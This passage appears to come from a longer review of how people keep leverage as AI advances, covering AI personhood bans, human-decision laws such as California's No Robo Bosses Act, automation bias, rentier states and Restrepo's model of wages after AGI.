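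Planting errors would probably be the most useful test of human review, because approval rates alone are ambiguous. A reviewer who approves 99% of an agent's work may be careless, or the work may be good. If someone secretly adds serious mistakes to a few projects, how many the reviewer finds shows which is more likely. Giving the same projects to an AI reviewer would show whether people catch anything that it misses.

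High pay for experienced researchers could mean that checking has become more valuable, or that companies have stopped training people to replace them. It would be more informative to know how many beginners a laboratory hires and whether they can find planted errors after a few years.

AI laboratories have little reason to publish results that make their oversight look weak. Ghaffary reports that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to internal systems and data comparable to what its employees have. The evaluators could test the company's oversight and report what they found, but access alone wouldn't let them stop a project.

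## Legal authority and public consent

An outside evaluator might know as much about a dangerous project as a judge does, but only the judge can order a company to stop it. Bailiffs, banks and police officers act on the order because they accept the law that gives the judge that office. Authority differs from the other things people supply to AI because nobody has to obey a model, even if it writes rulings as well as a judge.

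Progress in AI doesn't automatically give machines legal authority, so how soon they replace people in roles that require it depends on politics. Legislatures could refuse to allow machine judges for centuries or approve them in an afternoon. People can also lose this leverage without any change in the law, if the person whose approval the law requires starts approving without thinking, or if a government no longer needs the cooperation of the people it governs.

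### What AI cannot do in its own name

Most legal scholars define a legal person as anything that can hold legal rights or duties. Liebman (2026) points out in *Legislating Nonpersonhood* that corporations, ships and municipalities already qualify. On this view, a legislature could make an AI system a legal person just by passing a law. A rival theory treats personhood as a bundle of separate features, such as having fundamental rights or being liable for harm. Under that theory, a legislature could presumably give AI some of these features and withhold the rest.

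Some American states have barred legal personhood for AI. Idaho was the first, in 2022, and its ban also covers animals, "environmental elements" and inanimate objects. The Utah Legislature's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) forbids any governmental entity to grant or recognise legal personhood for AI. Its definition of the term includes the rights and obligations of non-human persons, so a Utah court can't avoid the ban by treating an AI system as a kind of company. Tennessee followed in April 2026. According to Orrick, a law firm that tracks AI legislation, its law excludes AI from the definitions of "person", "human being", "life" and "natural person". FastDemocracy, a bill-tracking website, records a vote of 93 to 2.

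The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counted at least nine state legislatures that had introduced or passed bans on AI personhood. It lists North Dakota among the states that have passed one, but Liebman found that legislators there dropped the ban and passed only a general definition of "person". A Kentucky legislator has since proposed another ban (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*).

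Ohio's unusually detailed bill would bar AI from being a spouse or serving as an officer, director or manager, according to an analysis by the Ohio Legislative Service Commission. Signal Ohio reports that the bill would also bar AI from owning real estate and make developers responsible for any harm their systems caused. The bill was still in a House committee in April 2026.

Many sponsors of bills against AI personhood worry mainly about blame. Kiowa County Press' *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* quotes the bill's sponsor, Representative Maynard, who wants to stop the makers of self-driving cars from shifting responsibility for a crash onto the software. Tennessee's sponsors also worried about AI in positions of authority. In a press release, the Tennessee House Republicans cited chatbots on ballots and robots that companies had appointed as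 chief executives.

These laws keep a person or a company legally responsible for AI, but they don't stop AI from doing the work:

| Legal act | Who must do it in law | How AI can still do most of the work |
|---|---|---|
| Own property | A person or company | A company holds the title and AI manages the property |
| Sign a contract | A person or company that the contract binds | AI negotiates and accepts the terms |
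| Be liable for harm | A person or company | AI makes the choice and the company pays for the damage |
| Hold office | Usually a human being | The office-holder follows AI's advice |

The law may require little human attention, even for binding contracts. Since 2000, a US federal statute on electronic signatures has recognised contracts made by "electronic agents", meaning programs that act without a person reviewing each step. The program's action must be legally attributable to someone the contract binds. A company can therefore buy a thousand tonnes of steel without any employee reading the order.

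Bans on AI personhood also don't change the legal status of corporations. Liebman cites the legal scholar Linda Halsey's argument that Idaho's ban conflicts with the status of "autonomous corporations", companies that operate through AI. Even if AI made all of a company's decisions, the company could still own land, make contracts and go to court. A ban therefore gives leverage to whoever controls that company, and gives everyone else a party they can sue.

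The Regulatory Review objects that none of these laws has an expiry date, so legislators may never reconsider them as AI changes. That is a fair criticism of how the laws treat AI, but a later legislature can still repeal them. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal-rights group, is already challenging Utah's law in court.

### Laws that require a human decision

Some laws require a person to take part in a decision. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers high-risk systems, including many that employers use to hire staff and lenders use to assess borrowers. Developers must design these systems so that a person can understand their limits, disregard or reverse their output, stop them, and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features, two qualified people must normally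 confirm the match before anyone acts on it.

The EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest. These duties will make it possible for a person to refuse to use a system or its output, but they can't guarantee that anyone will. Each organisation that uses a high-risk system will choose its own overseers, who must have the necessary skill, training and authority.

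California has a narrower rule for employers. On 30 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed the No Robo Bosses Act, which forbids them to rely solely on an automated system when they fire or discipline someone. According to National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026), the act takes effect on 1 July 2027. If an employer relies "primarily" on such a system, a person must corroborate the decision with the underlying data or other evidence, such as the employee's work or interviews with witnesses. If the reviewer can't corroborate the decision, the employer may not use the system's output.

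National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* (2026) gives the example of software that reads timecards and flags an employee as often absent. If a reviewer checks the file and finds that the employee was on protected leave, the employer couldn't use the flag as a reason to fire them.

Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2025, objecting that it imposed requirements on businesses using "even the most innocuous tools" (Elletson, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*, 2025). That bill covered independent contractors as well as employees, and almost every employment decision, including hiring and promotion (National Law Review, *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, 2026).

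A companion law covers mass layoffs caused by automation. Employers must tell workers which jobs and tasks AI is taking over, under the heading "This notice is for a technology displacement," but they can still go ahead with the layoffs. When an employer replaces a whole department with software, the workers therefore get only a more detailed notice, not the human review that California guarantees when software flags someone for skipping work.

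The No Robo Bosses Act lets an employer choose the reviewer, so the employer can easily replace a troublesome reviewer with a more agreeable one. People whose approval is required have a stronger position if they must hold a licence. PYMNTS's *AI Can't Fire You in California Without a Human* reports that another new California law bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgment. According to ITPro's *California bans firing by 'robo boss'* (2026), lawyers there may no longer hand core work wholly to AI. A hospital that wants to replace a stubborn doctor has to find another doctor, who could lose their licence for approving whatever the AI recommends.

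### Signing without deciding

After the American housing crash, an employee of the mortgage company GMAC testified that he signed about 10,000 foreclosure documents a month, or about one a minute during normal working hours. The law required a person to swear that the facts were correct, but this pace left him little time to check them. The practice became known as robo-signing. In 2012 five large mortgage companies agreed to a $25 billion settlement over this and other abuses.

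A required signature gives people influence only if the signer can understand the decision, has time to examine it and can refuse without being punished. The refusal also has to stop the action, so the signer has no leverage if the company can get someone else to sign.

Studies show that people often accept nearly all the automated advice they receive. Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that someone who has reported domestic violence will be attacked again. A 2022 external audit by the Eticas Foundation found that officers kept the system's risk score in about 95% of cases. In Poland, job centres used a program to sort unemployed people into groups that received different kinds of help. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, reported in 2019 that staff had questioned fewer than 1 in 100 of the program's decisions.

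As with AI research, high approval rates don't show how carefully people checked the advice, because the advice may be good. Frequent refusal doesn't prove care either. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006), a review of earlier research, found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of the warnings they received. Many of those warnings were irrelevant, and doctors who see many irrelevant warnings may start dismissing useful ones too.

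*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined whether judges improved bail decisions by overriding an algorithm's recommendations. Among the judges studied, 90% did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and 10% did better. This gives employers and governments a respectable reason to discourage overrides, but doing so could also prevent the ones that improve decisions. A rule that only requires a human to be involved doesn't select for the judges who make those better overrides.

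TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) stresses that under California's law a person can't merely approve the machine's decision and must bring evidence for it. But nobody has defined "primarily relies", so an employer could claim that a manager made the decision and only glanced at the score, and the employee would have to prove otherwise. Europe's highest court addressed a similar tactic in 2023, when it ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. Courts can therefore look past a nominal decision-maker if someone brings a case.

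Whether a company does a real review depends partly on its chance of being caught if it doesn't. Suppose a proper review costs $200, signing off without reading the case costs nothing, and the penalty for skipping the review is $20,000. A company that cares only about money will skip the review unless it faces at least a 1% chance of paying the penalty. State officials and local prosecutors can enforce the California law, but they can't inspect every dismissal.

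### Figureheads and rival jurisdictions

A company that wants AI to run it can keep a human director who agrees to everything. Such people are already available for hire. In 2012 the Guardian and the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists identified 28 people who served as directors of more than 21,500 companies between them, an average of nearly 770 each. These nominee directors lent their names to firms that other people controlled. Nobody could supervise 770 companies, so their customers were paying for a name, which costs little because so many people can offer one.

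Personal liability can make a figurehead more expensive to hire. Someone who might go to prison for signing a false statement has a reason to read it first, or at least to charge more. A company can weaken this deterrent by insuring its directors or promising to cover their legal costs, but they would still have to serve any prison sentence themselves.

Companies can also look for a more permissive place to incorporate. Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, requires every director of a corporation to be a natural person. But American states generally recognise companies formed in other states and let the home state's law govern their internal management. If one state allowed a board with no people on it, AI-run companies formed there could operate in much of the country.

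An AI may already be able to run some types of company without any human members. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that a person could form a limited liability company, write an agreement that makes it follow an algorithm's decisions, and then withdraw as its only member. Other lawyers doubt that courts would accept this. A ban on AI personhood might not prevent it, because the legal person would be the company, not the AI.

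Political pressure can weaken rules too. HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) reports that nearly all of the state's attempts to regulate AI stalled in 2026, six months after President Trump warned states not to. California still passed a law, but the final version left out gig workers.

Competition between jurisdictions doesn't always favour looser rules. Washington, South Carolina and Missouri all considered bills denying legal personhood to the same 11 kinds of entity, with definitions copied from Utah's law. The EU applies its AI Act to foreign companies that sell AI systems in its market, so moving the head office abroad doesn't exempt them. Rules about local activities, such as firing a warehouse worker in Fresno, are harder to escape than rules about who may sit on a board.

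An army is a harder case, because a country's rules don't bind its rivals. A government could sincerely want human officers to make every decision and still drop the requirement for fear of falling behind rivals that don't have one. Kulveit and colleagues describe this pressure.

### Why governments need the governed

Public consent comes from millions of people, most of whom hold no public office. Elections are its most visible form, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments also listen because they need people to pay taxes, serve in armies and staff the administration. They draw on the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that this need helped make states more responsive. A government that wants productive workers and motivated soldiers has reason to provide schools and extend political rights.

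Dictators also need people to guard the palace and arrest the opposition, and those people can refuse. In August 1991, members of an elite Soviet unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the attempted coup collapsed within days. Kulveit and colleagues add that even tax collection depends mostly on voluntary compliance, since no state can force everyone to pay all the time.

AI could reduce each of these needs. If AI does most jobs, the state can tax the profits of AI companies instead of wages. With autonomous weapons and automated surveillance, a government would need fewer soldiers and police officers, who might disobey orders, and could more easily stop protests before they grew. AI could also draft laws and process benefit claims. Citizens would still vote, but politicians would lose much less by ignoring them between elections, or by cancelling an election.

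This argument claims that technology changes how much a state needs its people, and that states treat people worse when they need them less. Kulveit and colleagues support both claims mainly with examples. Research on armies and oil offers a partial test.

### The rise and fall of mass armies

In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage collected data on the armies of thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. They found that railways greatly increased the size of armies in the nineteenth century by letting governments move and feed far more men. In the late twentieth century, weapons that could strike accurately from a distance made very large armies less useful, and governments shrank them.

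Onorato and colleagues found little evidence that the French Revolution marked a turning point in how many people states mobilised, although many historians credit it with creating the mass army by giving ordinary men a nation to fight for. This finding favours the claim that technology determines how many soldiers a state needs. The study measured armies, so it doesn't show what happens to citizens' rights when states need fewer soldiers.

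The United States offers a rough test of whether rights outlast the dependence that helped win them. During the Vietnam War, campaigners argued that anyone old enough to fight was old enough to vote, and in 1971 a constitutional amendment lowered the voting age to 18. The government stopped drafting soldiers less than two years later, but 18-year-olds kept the vote.

Taxes on the rich have been less durable. Scheve and Stasavage argue in *Taxing the Rich* (2016) that democracies taxed the wealthy most heavily in the era of mass warfare, when it seemed unfair that the poor should risk their lives while the rich kept their profits. That argument lost force as mass armies disappeared. The top US federal income tax rate was 94% in 1944 and is now 37%. Congress can change a tax rate with an ordinary law, whereas taking the vote from 18-year-olds would require another constitutional amendment.

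People can keep a right after the state stops needing what they gave in exchange for it, much as retired dockworkers kept their pensions. But governments that ended conscription still needed workers, taxpayers and officials. Nobody has seen what happens to voting rights when a state needs hardly anyone as a soldier, worker, taxpayer or official.

### Does oil money weaken democracy?

Countries with large oil revenues are closer to the situation that worries Kulveit and colleagues. Their governments don't have to collect much tax and can use the oil money to keep the army and other powerful groups loyal. Political scientists call these countries rentier states.

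*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. Countries that depended more on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after accounting for differences such as income. Ross found some support for two explanations, that low taxes and generous spending reduce the demand for democracy and that oil money pays for repression.

In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) challenged the claim that resource wealth makes countries more authoritarian. A country may have both oil and a dictator for unrelated reasons. Saudi Arabia, for example, was a monarchy before anyone found oil there. Haber and Menaldo therefore tested whether each country became more authoritarian as it came to rely more on oil and minerals, over a much longer period than earlier studies. They found no such link, and some of their results even suggested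 that resources helped democracy.

In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) replied that this long view mixes two eras. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil. Governments then took control of the industry and began to receive far more of the money. Using Haber and Menaldo's data, Andersen and Ross found that since then oil wealth has made dictatorships less likely to become democracies.

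Oil money probably helps existing dictatorships survive, if the government receives it. The evidence that it destroys established democracies is much weaker. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. This is somewhat reassuring for countries where people already have the vote, but it suggests that oil money makes the vote harder to win where they don't.

AI revenue could be more dangerous than oil revenue. Oil revenue may free a ruler from depending on taxpayers, but the ruler still needs people to police the streets and run the ministries. AI could replace those people and also fund the government. Unlike oilfields, the companies providing the money might be able to move elsewhere. A state that relied on them would have to take their wishes seriously, so politicians might not gain the influence that citizens lost.

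### Revolt before replacement

Jedlička's complaint that Kulveit and colleagues leave out opposition applies to their account of the state too, since a movement, an election or a riot could change a country's course. He also expects outcomes to differ between countries. The EU's strong labour protections might soften the shock, and China's ruling party can control both the technology and public discussion of it. Kulveit and colleagues predict a global and permanent loss of influence, which seems harder to believe if countries respond so differently.

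Jedlička's most original point is that fear of AI might prevent human powerlessness, if enough people predict it and act on the prediction. A bank run has the opposite effect, because customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and make it fail, even if it was sound. He calls such a reaction to AI a "social singularity", a political upheaval that comes before the technological singularity and changes its course.

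The best reply is that opposition needs some way to put pressure on its target. A strike works because an employer needs labour. Voters can remove a government only if officials count the ballots honestly and the loser leaves office, and a crowd in the street is safer when the police might refuse to shoot. AI could remove these kinds of dependence. Jedlička shows that people will probably resist, but doesn't show that they could still win once companies and governments no longer needed them.

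His argument about expectations still partly holds despite this reply, because it concerns people who act early. Workers today can still strike, and police officers and soldiers are still human. A movement could use that leverage to keep people in those jobs by law, or to write protections into a constitution, where later governments would find them harder to remove. California's unions have won a law that is a small start, but it doesn't stop an employer from automating the job itself.

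One problem with early action is that most people haven't yet lost anything. Jedlička admits that current protests are too small to halt the spread of AI. He also expects some people to defend AI, including those who work for AI companies or whose income depends on them, and their numbers may grow as the industry does. Jedlička warns that if a government suppresses a revolt, the existing order could become stronger and last for decades, during which the government could replace the soldiers and officials who might have sided with the next revolt.

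## What human work earns once machines can do all of it

If machines could do every kind of work, future strikers and rebels would have less to withhold. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) works out what their labour would then be worth. Pascual Restrepo is a Yale economist who studies automation and has sat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025. In his model, people keep working and earning wages, but the economy would barely change if they stopped.

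### Work by people and work by compute

Restrepo treats the economy as a long list of kinds of work, such as growing food, repairing power lines and writing novels. People can do each kind, and so can compute, meaning computing power. The amount of any one kind that gets done is

X = L + Q/α,

where L is human work, Q is the compute assigned to the task, and α is the compute it takes to match one unit of human work. If an hour of bookkeeping takes 5 units of compute, then 10 hours from people and 100 units of compute give 10 + 100/5 = 30 hours' worth of bookkeeping.

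Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, here means knowing how to do every kind of work with some finite amount of compute. That makes it possible to automate everything, but not always worthwhile. Matching a good therapist, for example, might take so much compute that its owner would rather use it for something else. For physical work, compute also includes the energy that machines use. Restrepo assumes that total compute is limited at any moment but grows without end.

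He divides work into two types. The economy can keep growing only if bottleneck work expands or its value rises without limit. His examples include producing food and energy, maintaining infrastructure, science and policing. Supplementary work can stay fixed while the economy grows, and its price stays bounded. He suggests crafts, literature, hospitality, customer support, judicial work and perhaps academic economics, but stresses that the boundary between the two types depends on what people come to want.

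The economists Benzell and Fradkin explain the difference with food in their podcast *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?* If a sandwich needs both peanut butter and jelly, a shortage of jelly limits the number of sandwiches. A shortage of margarine matters much less, because people can use butter. Fradkin thinks "bottleneck" is a confusing word, since many economists use it for a small step that AI can't yet do, such as supplying a bank account number. In Restrepo's model, a task can be a bottleneck even if AI does it very well.

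### Why machines take over the bottlenecks

Suppose only people repaired power lines. The number of people would stay roughly fixed while compute kept growing, so everything else would expand and repairs would not. Each repair would become more valuable until compute, however inefficient at the job, produced more value there than anywhere else. The owners of compute would then use it for repairs. The same happens with all other work that limits growth. Some supplementary work, which growth does not depend on, stays entirely human because its value never rises far enough to attract compute.

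An example with invented numbers shows how this changes the economy. Suppose there are 100 workers and two kinds of work, both bottlenecks. Output is the square root of the product of the two amounts of work, and one unit of compute does as much as one worker at any task it can do.

Without machines, 100 people split evenly between two jobs produce √(50 × 50) = 50. If we add 10,000 units of compute that can do only one of the jobs, all the people move to the other, and output rises to √(100 × 10,000) = 1,000. With the jobs divided this way, labour and compute are multiplied together, so output would be zero if either were missing.

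Once compute can do both jobs, output depends on the sum of the two capacities instead of their product. The economy has 10,000 + 100 = 10,100 units of working capacity and puts half into each job, so output is √(5,050 × 5,050) = 5,050, half the total.

In a competitive market, each worker earns what output would lose if that one worker left:

| | No machines | Machines can do one job | Machines can do both jobs |
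|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 50 | 1,000 | 5,050 |
| Total wages | 50 | 500 | 50 |
| Labour's share of income | 100% | 50% | 1% |
| Output if half the people stop work | 25 | 707 | 5,025 |
| Output if everyone stops work | 0 | 0 | 5,000 |

When machines can do only one of the two jobs, a general strike costs the owners of compute everything they earn. When machines can do both, a strike cuts output by 50 but also saves the owners 50 in wages, so they earn 5,000 with or without it.

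This also holds in Restrepo's full model, where workers' combined contribution to output equals their total wages, even if some do supplementary work. However, compute moves to new tasks instantly in the model. In practice, a sudden walkout could still do damage until the owners had reassigned their machines.

### The cap on wages and on labour's share

Once machines do all the bottleneck work, total output is

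Y = A × (Q + human work measured in compute),

plus whatever supplementary workers add. A is the output that one more unit of compute produces. If replacing a plumber would take 20 units of compute, the plumber can earn at most 20 × A, because that is what the replacement would cost. This is the price ceiling, with compute as the substitute. For someone who can do several jobs, the cap depends on the one that takes the most compute.

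In supplementary jobs done only by people, workers earn less than the cap on their wages, which is the cost of the compute that could replace them. If musicians cost more than that compute, for example, someone would replace them. Restrepo explains that such work stays human because so many people are available to do it that their wages are too low for automation to save money.

These caps also limit labour's share of all income. If H is the compute it would take to replace all human work,

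labour's share ≤ H / (Q + H).

Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second. At the low estimate, ten billion people together perform 10²⁶ operations a second. If machines perform 10²⁸, labour's share of income is at most 10²⁶ / (10²⁸ + 10²⁶), or about 1%. At the high estimate, people also perform 10²⁸ and could earn up to half of all income. Machines would then need to perform about 10³⁰ to bring the limit down to 1%.

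These brain estimates are only a rough guide, because a machine might do the same job with far more or far less computation than a brain uses. Restrepo puts the world's present capacity at 10²¹, so reaching 10²⁸ would take about 23 doublings. (Readers may meet a more dramatic comparison in Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*, which gives 10¹⁸ as the capacity of all human brains combined. Restrepo's figure is for one brain.)

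### A good wage can be a tiny share

A worker's wage can rise while labour's share of national income falls, and to some extent this has happened already. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) reports that the American labour share fell from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019, and estimates that more automation would raise average wages while reducing the share further. In the model in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), labour's share starts to fall once AI and workers are moderately easy to substitute for each other, but wages fall only when substitution is about three times as easy.

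Restrepo proves that total wages after AGI are at least as high as before it, assuming that the economy already produces as much as it can. If a few workers left to set up a zone without AI, they could produce as much per person as workers did before AGI. If the AI economy had been paying them less than that, their departure would raise total output. The assumption rules this out, so the AI economy must have been paying them at least that much.

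The proof compares AGI with an economy where compute does no work, but in today's economy compute already does some. In the table, total wages are 50 with no machines and 50 when machines can do both jobs, which is consistent with the proof. But total wages are 500 when machines can do only one job, so workers lose nine-tenths of their pay once machines can do the second job too.

In *Discussion*, their published response to Restrepo, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) make the same objection without the arithmetic. They doubt that workers would gain by moving from today's partial automation to full automation, and cite research finding that wages have fallen when machines took over the most expert part of people's jobs. Restrepo's reassurance seems weakest here, because the people it is meant for already work alongside machines.

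How suddenly wages fall depends on what holds automation back. If people know how to automate a job but lack the compute, machines take over gradually and total wages keep rising. If compute is plentiful but the know-how is missing, as in the example, wages can drop on the day the know-how arrives. Until then, workers who do the last human bottleneck job earn a large premium because nobody can replace them.

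Lichtenberg thinks the current transition looks more like this second kind. Construction workers on data centres earn about 32% more than those on other sites, and some electricians earn $260,000 a year. By Restrepo's reasoning, that premium disappears when machines can do all of these workers' jobs.

### The argument from comparative advantage

Many economists give a more hopeful answer, based on the principle of comparative advantage. Two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything, because each can specialise in the work for which it gives up the least. The economics writer Noah Smith applies this principle to a doctor in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2026).

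In Smith's example, a certain amount of compute can produce $1,000 of value by doing a doctor's work for an hour, while a human doctor produces $200. But the same compute could produce $2,000 by doing electrical engineering. Using it for medicine would give up $1,000 of value, so the human gets the job despite producing a fifth as much.

Restrepo replies that this division of labour doesn't last if medicine is a bottleneck. As more compute goes into engineering while the number of doctors stays fixed, engineering becomes abundant and appointments become scarce. Eventually compute earns as much from an appointment as from engineering, and AI does both. The human doctor can still work, but earns only a fifth of what the compute earns. Restrepo adds that Ricardo, who devised the principle, never showed that both sides must specialise. When a large country trades with a small one, the large country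 can make both goods and set their relative price.

Smith and Restrepo agree that people have jobs because compute is scarce, but they disagree about what happens to its price. Smith expects the value of compute's best use to rise without limit as society gets richer, raising human pay too. In Restrepo's basic model, the price of compute settles at a constant, A, because all additional output comes from adding compute. Wages therefore stop rising while output continues to grow.

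Smith may still be right about wages. Restrepo also considers a version in which compute does scientific research and makes all work more productive, and his equation for it implies that wages rise with technology. If compute grows by 20% a year and technology improves by 10%, output grows by about 30% and wages by about 10%. Workers keep getting richer while their share of output shrinks towards zero.

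Comparative advantage alone doesn't guarantee good wages. *On comparative advantage and AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that comparative advantage determines who should do which task, not what anyone earns. Horses still had a comparative advantage in pulling things when motor vehicles replaced them. Smith accepts that the principle protects people only if something, such as a shortage of chips, limits AI without also limiting humans.

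### Work that people want from people

Restrepo's results depend on compute being able to replace people at everything. He defends this assumption with a thought experiment about an AI therapist that knows its patient perfectly, never tires and combines the skills of the best therapists in the world. He asks whether anyone would still insist on a human, and argues that winning over the few who might would just take more compute.

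Thompson and colleagues doubt that compute could replace athletes, because spectators value human struggle and achievement. Benzell gives the example of a Jewish ceremony in which the parents of a firstborn son pay five pieces of silver to a kohen, a member of the priestly family. Fradkin can imagine a virtual kohen collecting the money, but Benzell replies that a human rabbi would decide whether that counted.

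Thompson and colleagues don't think such exceptions would stop the economy from growing, because growth may only require machines to do enough of the work. But the exceptions could greatly affect labour's share. If people always spent 10% of their income on things that only humans could provide, and the money went to those workers, labour's share would never fall below 10%.

This is plausible because people's tastes change as they get richer. Thompson and colleagues point to evidence that people then spend a larger share of their income on healthcare, education and entertainment. Restrepo rules out such a shift by assuming constant returns, meaning that doubling every kind of work makes people twice as well off.

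A large share of this kind would give people a different kind of leverage than they have now. Striking footballers could extract a lot of money from rich fans, including data centre owners, but they couldn't shut off the electricity.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) disputes Restrepo's title and argues that people will be missed. It claims that AI workers operating without enough human oversight would produce output that looks valuable but isn't, and would damage the economy. People would therefore have to set goals, check results and accept liability. This is a serious concern about AI that people can't trust, but in Restrepo's model compute can eventually do the checking too. The disagreement is over whether any finite amount of compute could make an AI a reliable checker, and Restrepo's model assumes that it could.

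### If physical work stays hard

Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, is the observation that many physical skills are harder for machines than reasoning. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, uses it to argue that labour could keep a large share of income. Bara changes Restrepo's model by letting α, the cost of automating a task, be infinite for some physical bottleneck tasks, so that machines can never do them. Bara describes this as relaxing an assumption that all tasks cost the same to automate, but α already varies from task to task in Restrepo's model.

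Suppose mental and physical work combine as in the square-root example. If machines do all the mental work and people must always do the physical work, labour keeps half of all income however much compute there is. More generally, if physical work has a weight of β in this kind of formula, labour's share settles at β. Workers who could never be replaced would also keep the power to stop production.

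The result changes if machines can do physical work but need a lot of compute to do it. In Bara's numerical example, replacing an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much compute as replacing an hour of mental work, and total compute grows by about 22% a year. Machines can take over the mental work after 11.5 years and the physical work after 92.

The example has only about 500,000 workers. The table below applies the same method to five billion, then also assumes that compute doubles every year. The last row uses Restrepo's formula for labour's share.

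| Years until | Bara's example | Five billion workers | Five billion workers, compute doubling yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines can do all the mental work | 11.5 | 58 | 17 |
| Machines can do all the physical work | 92 | 138 | 40 |
| Labour's share falls to 1% | 115 | 161 | 47 |

Bara's table puts the share at zero by year 100, but Restrepo's formula gives about 17% then. The share still declines, but more slowly than Bara's table suggests.

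The years in the table are unreliable because the compute requirements are guesses and forecasts for robots vary widely. But the table does show that if compute keeps growing exponentially, even a ten-million-fold difference in those requirements delays the fall in labour's share by only decades. A delay that long could still cover the entire career of someone working today.

### Whether compute keeps growing

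Compute may not keep growing exponentially. Thompson and colleagues note that ordinary processors got 52% faster each year between 1994 and 2003, but only 4% faster each year between 2015 and 2018. Graphics processors have kept improving for longer, but face the same physical limits. If efficiency stops improving, doubling compute will require about twice the spending.

Labour could keep as much as half of all income indefinitely if total compute levelled off at 10²⁶ and human work was worth the same amount of compute. A 2024 study of computer vision estimated that people would remain the cheaper option for many tasks for decades, even if automation costs halved every year.

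Better algorithms can partly make up for slower chips. According to Thompson and colleagues, algorithmic improvements between 2014 and 2023 helped language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in training compute would have. In Restrepo's model, suppose a new algorithm halved α, the amount of compute needed to replace a worker, for every task. Each unit of compute would become twice as productive, but each worker would be worth half as many units, so wages would stay the same and labour's share of income would fall.

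The model also assumes that compute will grow, but somebody has to pay for that growth. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, Edhan and Hellman (2026) point out that workers' savings help finance automation. Replacing workers too quickly could therefore shrink the savings that pay for more machines. The economy reaches what Edhan and Hellman call "breakaway" when income from machines and artificial labour generates enough saving to fund further automation by itself.

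Workers' savings could therefore give them leverage before breakaway, for example if pension funds attached conditions to their investments. But in the model, investors who see breakaway coming expect wages to dry up, so it can be optimal for them to start relying less on workers' money while it is still useful. Savers who wait until just before breakaway to bargain may find that their money is no longer needed.

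### Land, energy and ownership

Restrepo's zone without AI would need land, and Benzell objects that a powerful AI economy might already have used the wood that people there would need to get started. Restrepo grants that his proof fails if other scarce resources limit output, but he thinks the danger is small, partly because AGI would help to expand the supply of land and energy. He also argues that the sum of wages and income from land would still rise. But that sum can rise even when wages fall, if rents go up by more, and tenants would then be worse off.

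Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, is much more pessimistic about wages when some resources can't grow. In his model, output depends on labour, capital and a fixed amount of land. If land has a weight of 0.1, expanding the labour supply and capital a thousandfold roughly halves wages (1000^(−0.1) ≈ 0.5). Better technology can offset this, but Barnett expects innovation to eventually hit physical limits.

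He estimates a one-in-three chance that within 20 years wages will fall below what a person needs to survive, and a two-in-three chance that they will within 100. By contrast, Benzell puts the chance that average real wages will be higher a century after AGI at about 70%, and Fradkin puts it at about 80%. These are personal guesses, and they differ widely even among people who take AGI seriously.

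*Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) finds that when automated goods get cheaper, rents on scarce things such as land rise if, and only if, people spend less on those goods in total. Suppose a family spends 60 on automated goods and 40 on housing, and the price of the goods halves. If the family buys the same amount as before, it has 30 left over to bid for a better location, and so do its neighbours. If it buys twice as much, it has nothing extra to spend on land.

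In response to the same danger, Smith favours laws that stop data centres from taking too much of the energy and land that people need. Such laws would protect people by limiting how much of these resources AI can use, even if they did nothing to make human labour more valuable.

The model also does not specify who owns the compute. In the example where machines can do both jobs, compute earns 5,000 and the 100 workers earn 50 in total. Sharing the compute income equally would give each person 50, a hundred times their wage of 0.5. Restrepo suggests paying people a universal income or treating compute as a public resource, like land, and distributing what it earns.

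But he assumes competitive markets, in which nobody has the power to set prices or wages. Thompson and colleagues warn that the shareholders of AGI companies could gain overwhelming political power, and that workers might then receive less than the value of what they produce. These shareholders could also resist a public claim on their compute, and by then a general strike would no longer cost them anything.
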